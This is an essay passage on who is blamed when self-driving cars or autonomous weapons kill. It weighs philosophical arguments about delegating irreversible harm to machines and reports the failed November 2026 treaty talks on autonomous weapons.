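Blame can also fall on one person when many people contributed to a death. Uber's car killed a woman in Tempe, and the company settled with her relatives within two weeks on undisclosed terms. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year, a grand jury charged the car's human operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

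The operator had failed to do her job, but she was working alone because Uber had cut operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. Nobody faced charges for that decision or for the design of the software.

The prosecutors had a simpler case against the operator, since a camera had filmed her looking down. To convict a manager, they would have had to show that a decision made months earlier, probably with other people's approval, was criminally careless and caused this death. The operator got a criminal record and the company that had designed her job paid a settlement, a result that Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes well.

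Britain has tried to change who is blamed. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person behind the wheel of an authorised car is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need, and senior managers can be personally liable. The penalties are heavier if someone dies. These offences would suit a case like Cruise's, but they would not apply to an honest company that missed a fatal fault despite careful testing. The victim's family might then receive the insurer's money and an investigator's report, but there might be nobody to prosecute.

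## Whether unappealable harm may be delegated to machines

Nobody can reverse a death, and when a carefully tested machine causes one, there may be nobody to blame. Some philosophers argue that institutions should not take lives in ways they cannot remedy, or that only a human may decide to take a life. They developed these arguments mostly for executions and autonomous weapons. A robotaxi company wants its cars to avoid hitting people, so an argument that works against a weapon may fail against a car.

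### Yost's argument from remedy

The philosopher Benjamin Yost (2023), in *The Impermissibility of Execution*, argues that states should abolish the death penalty even if some murderers deserve to die. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. A court that is unsure how much punishment someone deserves must risk punishing too little rather than risk punishing too much with no possibility of remedy.
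2. Courts are never sure enough in capital cases.
3. Nobody can remedy a wrongful execution.
4. Courts must therefore never choose execution.

The rule about risking too little punishment rests partly on what Yost calls the principle of remedy, that legal institutions must fix their mistakes. It also rests on a liberal state's duty to choose the less invasive of two means to the same end.

Yost accepts that some verdicts are beyond doubt but thinks courts cannot reliably tell which ones. This claim about uncertainty sounds too strong when a murderer has confessed and appears on video, but a technician who fakes a laboratory result hides it, and a test not yet invented may clear someone whom all the present evidence condemns. DNA evidence has cleared 375 wrongly convicted Americans since 1989, 21 of them on death row.

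Judges are never quite sure that a prison sentence is right. If doubt always required a shorter sentence, they would have to keep shortening sentences until everyone went free. Yost thinks they can stop short of that because the state can release and compensate people it has wrongly imprisoned. An institution may tolerate more error where it can correct the error later, as a bank can when it wrongly refuses a loan.

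### Davis's reply

Michael Davis argued in 1984 that irrevocability does not set execution apart from other punishments. *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment* (Yost, 2011) sets out his reasoning. In a strict sense, prison is irrevocable too, because nobody can give a prisoner back ten years, so anyone who opposes execution on that ground must also oppose prison. In a looser sense, a state revokes a punishment if it does everything in its power to compensate the person, or does enough that he would say the punishment was worth it. Davis thinks a state can sometimes do this even for the dead, because people have interests that outlive them.

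Yost gives an example on Davis's behalf. A poor father with an incurable disease lives only to give his daughter a better life. The state executes him for a murder he did not commit, discovers its mistake, clears his name and pays his daughter a million dollars. He might well have chosen this outcome over the few years he had left.

Yost answers that compensation is only part of revoking a punishment. If a state paid an innocent prisoner a fortune but kept her in her cell, nobody would say it had revoked her punishment. The state must also give her back control over her life, which it cannot do for someone it has killed.

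This is a good answer to Davis, although it doesn't quite separate prison from execution. A man who dies in prison a year before a court clears him never regains control of his life either, but prison at least gives the court time to find its mistake while he is alive. Yost's test also distinguishes between two injuries that are equally irreversible on a strict definition. A woman who can't walk after a crash can still direct her own life, unlike a woman who dies in it.

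### From punishment to traffic

A state that abolishes execution can imprison murderers for life instead, which serves much the same purposes and lets the state correct a mistake. But if a city bans robotaxis, it gets human drivers, who also kill pedestrians. Those deaths can't be remedied either, so a rule against irremediable harm gives the city no reason to prefer human drivers. The rule would also forbid surgery and ambulances if it applied to every activity that might kill somebody by mistake.

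Intention matters too, because a state that executes an innocent man meant to kill him, while a company whose car hits a pedestrian was trying to avoid it. Yost derives the duty of remedy from the limits on a state's power to coerce its citizens, but a robotaxi company is not punishing anybody. The regulator that licenses the cars is a state institution, but it is choosing between two sources of accidental death.

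Some of Yost's reasoning does carry over. Designers should choose an option that leaves mistakes correctable when it would do the job nearly as well. For the Cruise car in San Francisco, that option was to stay where it had stopped. Yost also points out that a state can always abolish execution, though it can't undo one. A regulator can likewise keep its permission for self-driving cars easy to withdraw.

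His point about hidden errors also applies here, because nobody can tell beforehand which emergencies the software will judge correctly. The company therefore can't give the software only those emergencies and leave the rest to people. It has to decide whether to trust the software with all of them.

### Eggert on putting wrongs right

The philosopher Linda Eggert gives a different reason for caution. She thinks there is moral value in putting a wrong right, over and above whatever good it does the victim. When a drunk driver kills someone, he can admit that he wronged her, apologise to her family and accept punishment. When a machine kills someone, a responsibility gap may leave nobody who can do those things. Her argument has three steps:

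1. Being able to put wrongs right is valuable in itself.
2. Handing harmful decisions to machines can remove some ways of putting wrongs right.
3. There is therefore a reason, though not a decisive one, against handing them over.

One might object that this resembles the sale of indulgences, because a company buys permission to hurt people by promising to pay for it later. Eggert replies that the possibility of compensation does not make the harm more permissible. She claims only that, other things being equal, a world in which people can address wrongs is better than one in which they can't.

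If self-driving cars kill fewer people but leave nobody to answer for some of the deaths, a society has to choose between reducing harm and being able to rectify it. Eggert identifies this conflict and doesn't claim to resolve it fully. But she says it would be "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that somebody can rectify it. That would treat people as means to the giving and receiving of compensation. It would also put rectification ahead of people's rights, when rectification matters only because those rights do, and the best way to respect a person's right not to be killed is to avoid killing her.

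A little arithmetic shows how much weight rectification would need. Suppose human drivers cause H injuries and machines would cause M over the same distance. Let r be the share of an injury's badness that people can put right only when a human driver was at fault. Human drivers then do less uncorrected harm only if

M > (1 − r) × H.

Let r be the share of what is bad about being injured that a human driver's apology and punishment cancel. If r is 2%, machines are preferable once they cause fewer than 98 injuries for every 100 caused by human drivers. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes. With a reduction that large, human drivers would be preferable only if r were above 82%, which no victim is likely to accept.

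The claim that machines remove ways of putting wrongs right is also weaker for cars than for machines that choose their own aims, because people at the carmaker can apologise for setting a bad rule in advance. The ability to put wrongs right therefore works best as a tie-breaker. If two braking systems are equally safe, a regulator has good reason to choose the one that keeps better records and comes from a company that will answer for its errors.

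### Asaro on human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who campaigns against autonomous weapons, objects to machines that kill even if they rarely make mistakes. In a 2012 article he argued, roughly, as follows:

1. Taking a life is arbitrary unless someone has weighed the reasons for and against taking it in the particular circumstances.
2. Only a human can weigh those reasons, because doing so requires an understanding of what a life is worth.
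3. A machine that decides to kill therefore kills arbitrarily, however accurate it is.

In Asaro's view, due process includes a person's chance to question whether a rule fits her case and to appeal to another human's understanding. A program that applies its rule and fires gives her no such chance.

The demand for weighed reasons is plausible when somebody sets out to kill, but it makes little sense for most traffic deaths. A driver who looks up too late and hits a pedestrian has not weighed any reasons for killing her, and her death would be no better if he had. He owed her attention and a sensible speed. A self-driving car can provide both without understanding why her life matters.

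The argument is stronger against a car that steers into a bystander to save three other people, because software would then be selecting someone to die. Asaro's supporters could reasonably say that a human should have weighed that choice, and a human can do so only when the company writes the rule.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in 2015 on the grounds that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which takes imagination and an ability to see certain facts as morally important. They concluded that a machine would sometimes go wrong in cases its programmers had not foreseen.

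Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly. Suppose a soldier in a just war hates the enemy's ethnic group and joined up to kill its members. He obeys every law of war and shoots only legitimate targets. Most people would still find something wrong with his killing, because he does it for the wrong reasons. They think a machine has a similar defect because it can't act for moral reasons at all.

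The comparison is imperfect because the machine's lack of a motive seems a lesser fault than the soldier's hatred. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe the machine's decisions as deficient in at least one respect, which leaves open whether large enough benefits could outweigh the deficiency.

Eggert defends a duty to entrust moral decisions only to agents who can want to do the right thing, but she thinks the duty's importance varies with the task. A human should probably sentence criminals, while nobody objects to a machine sorting recycling. Stopping for a pedestrian is far more serious than sorting recycling, but it rarely calls for moral judgement. Everyone agrees that the car should stop, and the difficulty is seeing the pedestrian early enough. She therefore has every reason to prefer a car that stops in time, even if it doesn't care about her, over a caring driver who brakes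 too late.

### The reply from lives saved

The simplest case for delegation is that it saves lives. *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* accepts that self-driving cars will probably be safer than human drivers in the long run, but stresses that they can't interpret a street in terms of human values. If both claims are true, anyone who rejects the cars because they lack moral understanding must explain why that understanding matters more than the lives the cars would save.

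This reply needs evidence. If only the number of deaths counts, it also permits too much, because it would justify Harris's organ lottery. It also treats who dies as irrelevant. Eggert notes that self-driving cars will save some people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, and will kill some people who would otherwise have been safe. Someone in the second group might reasonably question why the overall statistics should matter to her.

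### Justifying a risk beforehand

Contractualists try to answer her without simply adding up lives. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so a small benefit to a million people does not automatically outweigh one person's serious loss.

Some contractualists, including Johann Frick, assess risky policies by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose human drivers kill 20 pedestrians a year in a city of a million people, and self-driving cars would kill eight. If the risk is evenly spread, each resident's yearly chance of being killed falls from 20 to eight in a million. Every resident gains, so nobody has a good reason to reject the cars. Germany's ethics commission reasoned in much the same way when it compared crash programming to vaccination.

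This is a stricter test than counting lives. Suppose 10,000 of the residents use wheelchairs, and the software is so bad at recognising them that their risk rises to 50 in a million while everyone else's falls to eight. The cars would still kill only eight or nine people a year, and someone who only counts lives would approve. But every wheelchair user could object that the policy makes her less safe for other people's benefit. The company would have to correct the fault or keep the cars away from wheelchair users until it did.

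A lottery that selected a few people for lethal medical experiments might also improve everyone's chances beforehand. Frick therefore also requires that each stage of a policy be justifiable to each person given the information available at that stage. Once the lottery has selected someone, nobody can justify the experiment to that person. Emergency braking passes this test more easily, because at the moment of danger it is meant to keep the car from hitting the pedestrian. A rule that steers the car into a bystander has the same problem as the lottery.

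### The complaint of the person harmed

Suppose one of the eight people killed is a woman who would have survived if the city had kept its human drivers. Judged in advance, the cars lowered her risk by 12 in a million, but that is a poor answer to someone who has lost her life. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will seriously harm somebody, that person's objection should reflect the whole harm, even if we don't yet know who that person will be.

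The city could justify allowing the cars even when her death is counted in full. Without them, 20 people would have died, and each would have had just as serious an objection. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong objections.

But she may have a narrower complaint about the fault that killed her, not about self-driving cars in general. The city assumes that her risk was necessary to save others. If the company could have found and corrected the fault cheaply, that risk was unnecessary, because the corrected cars would have saved the others just as well. This complaint fully applies to the woman killed in Tempe, since Uber could have corrected its software beforehand.

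Even when nobody could have found the fault, the victim died under a policy that made other people safer. Those people owe her family compensation and an honest account of what happened. Neither makes up for her death, but withholding them would add a second wrong that was easy to avoid.

### Cars and autonomous weapons

Many of the arguments against delegation are much stronger for weapons that select and attack people.

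| | Emergency braking | Autonomous weapon aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To avoid hitting anyone | To kill or injure someone |
| Time | Usually a second or two | Often minutes or longer, depending on the target |
| How a person becomes involved | She happens to be in the way | Software classifies her as a target |
| Effect of waiting | May kill her | Often keeps her alive, though it may endanger others |
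| Effect of better performance | Fewer deaths | Fewer mistaken deaths, but perhaps more intended ones |

Holding fire leaves a person alive while someone checks who she is, so a weapon's decision to attack is more like the deportation cases than like a car's decision just before a crash. A drone that circles a village for 20 minutes could send its operator a picture before attacking. Armies answer that the enemy may jam the connection and that a delay can get their own soldiers killed. Those difficulties are real, but a commander can still limit the area, duration and type of target before launch.

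Surrender is the nearest thing to an appeal on a battlefield. A soldier who raises her hands shows the enemy that she is giving up, and she acquires a right not to be attacked. A human opponent may ignore her, but a machine that can't recognise surrender removes her only chance to appeal.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge. If he is right, they could spare civilians, but no public record comparable to Waymo's mileage supports the claim. States might also go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Eggert adds that we may excuse a terrified soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake, but fear can't excuse a machine's mistake, so she thinks the rules for machines should be stricter than those for soldiers.

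Some weapons have a good deal in common with emergency braking. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, has only seconds to act and aims at objects rather than people. But software can mistake an aircraft with people in it for a missile, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

### The treaty talks after November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war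 cover these weapons.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide later whether it should be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3.30. Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the other reports also describe a weakened text.

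A majority of the participating governments wanted more than an extension of talks. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, though JURIST reports that the 98 include states that were merely open to negotiating one. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to go further and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

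Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments agreed the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, which would probably not include Russia or the United States. For now, the existing laws of war still require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, but no global treaty specifically requires a human to approve each target.

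### Conditions for delegation

Most of these philosophers wrote about only one kind of decision, so parts of the table extend their reasoning to cases they did not discuss.

| Position | Condition for emergency braking | Condition for weapons aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy (Yost) | No equally good option leaves mistakes correctable, and the regulator can withdraw its permission | Holding fire or capturing the person would not serve the same purpose |
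| Compensation (Davis) | The company compensates victims generously, through their families if necessary | The state does the same for people it attacks by mistake |
| Rectification (Eggert) | The system reduces harm, and someone can answer for its errors where this costs no lives | The weapon attacks only people who have lost their protection from attack, under stricter rules than soldiers follow |
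| Human judgement (Asaro) | The car does not select anyone to be killed | A human weighs the reasons for each killing |
| Right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | The benefits outweigh the lack of moral motives | The same, but with a much heavier burden of proof |
| Lives saved | Good evidence shows fewer deaths than with human drivers | Good evidence shows fewer deaths, including those in any extra wars |
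| Justification beforehand (Frick) | Each person could accept the risk, at every stage | Hard to meet, since the weapon singles out a person who gains nothing |
| Complaint afterwards (Reibetanz) | The benefits justify even a full-sized objection from the person killed | The same, for every civilian the weapon may kill |

A braking system could meet every condition in the middle column. The condition that it not select anyone to be killed would be the easiest to break by accident, because a company can add a rule for steering into bystanders in an ordinary software update. A regulator that had approved the car for braking in its lane would need to review that update as a new decision, even if simulations showed that it saved lives.
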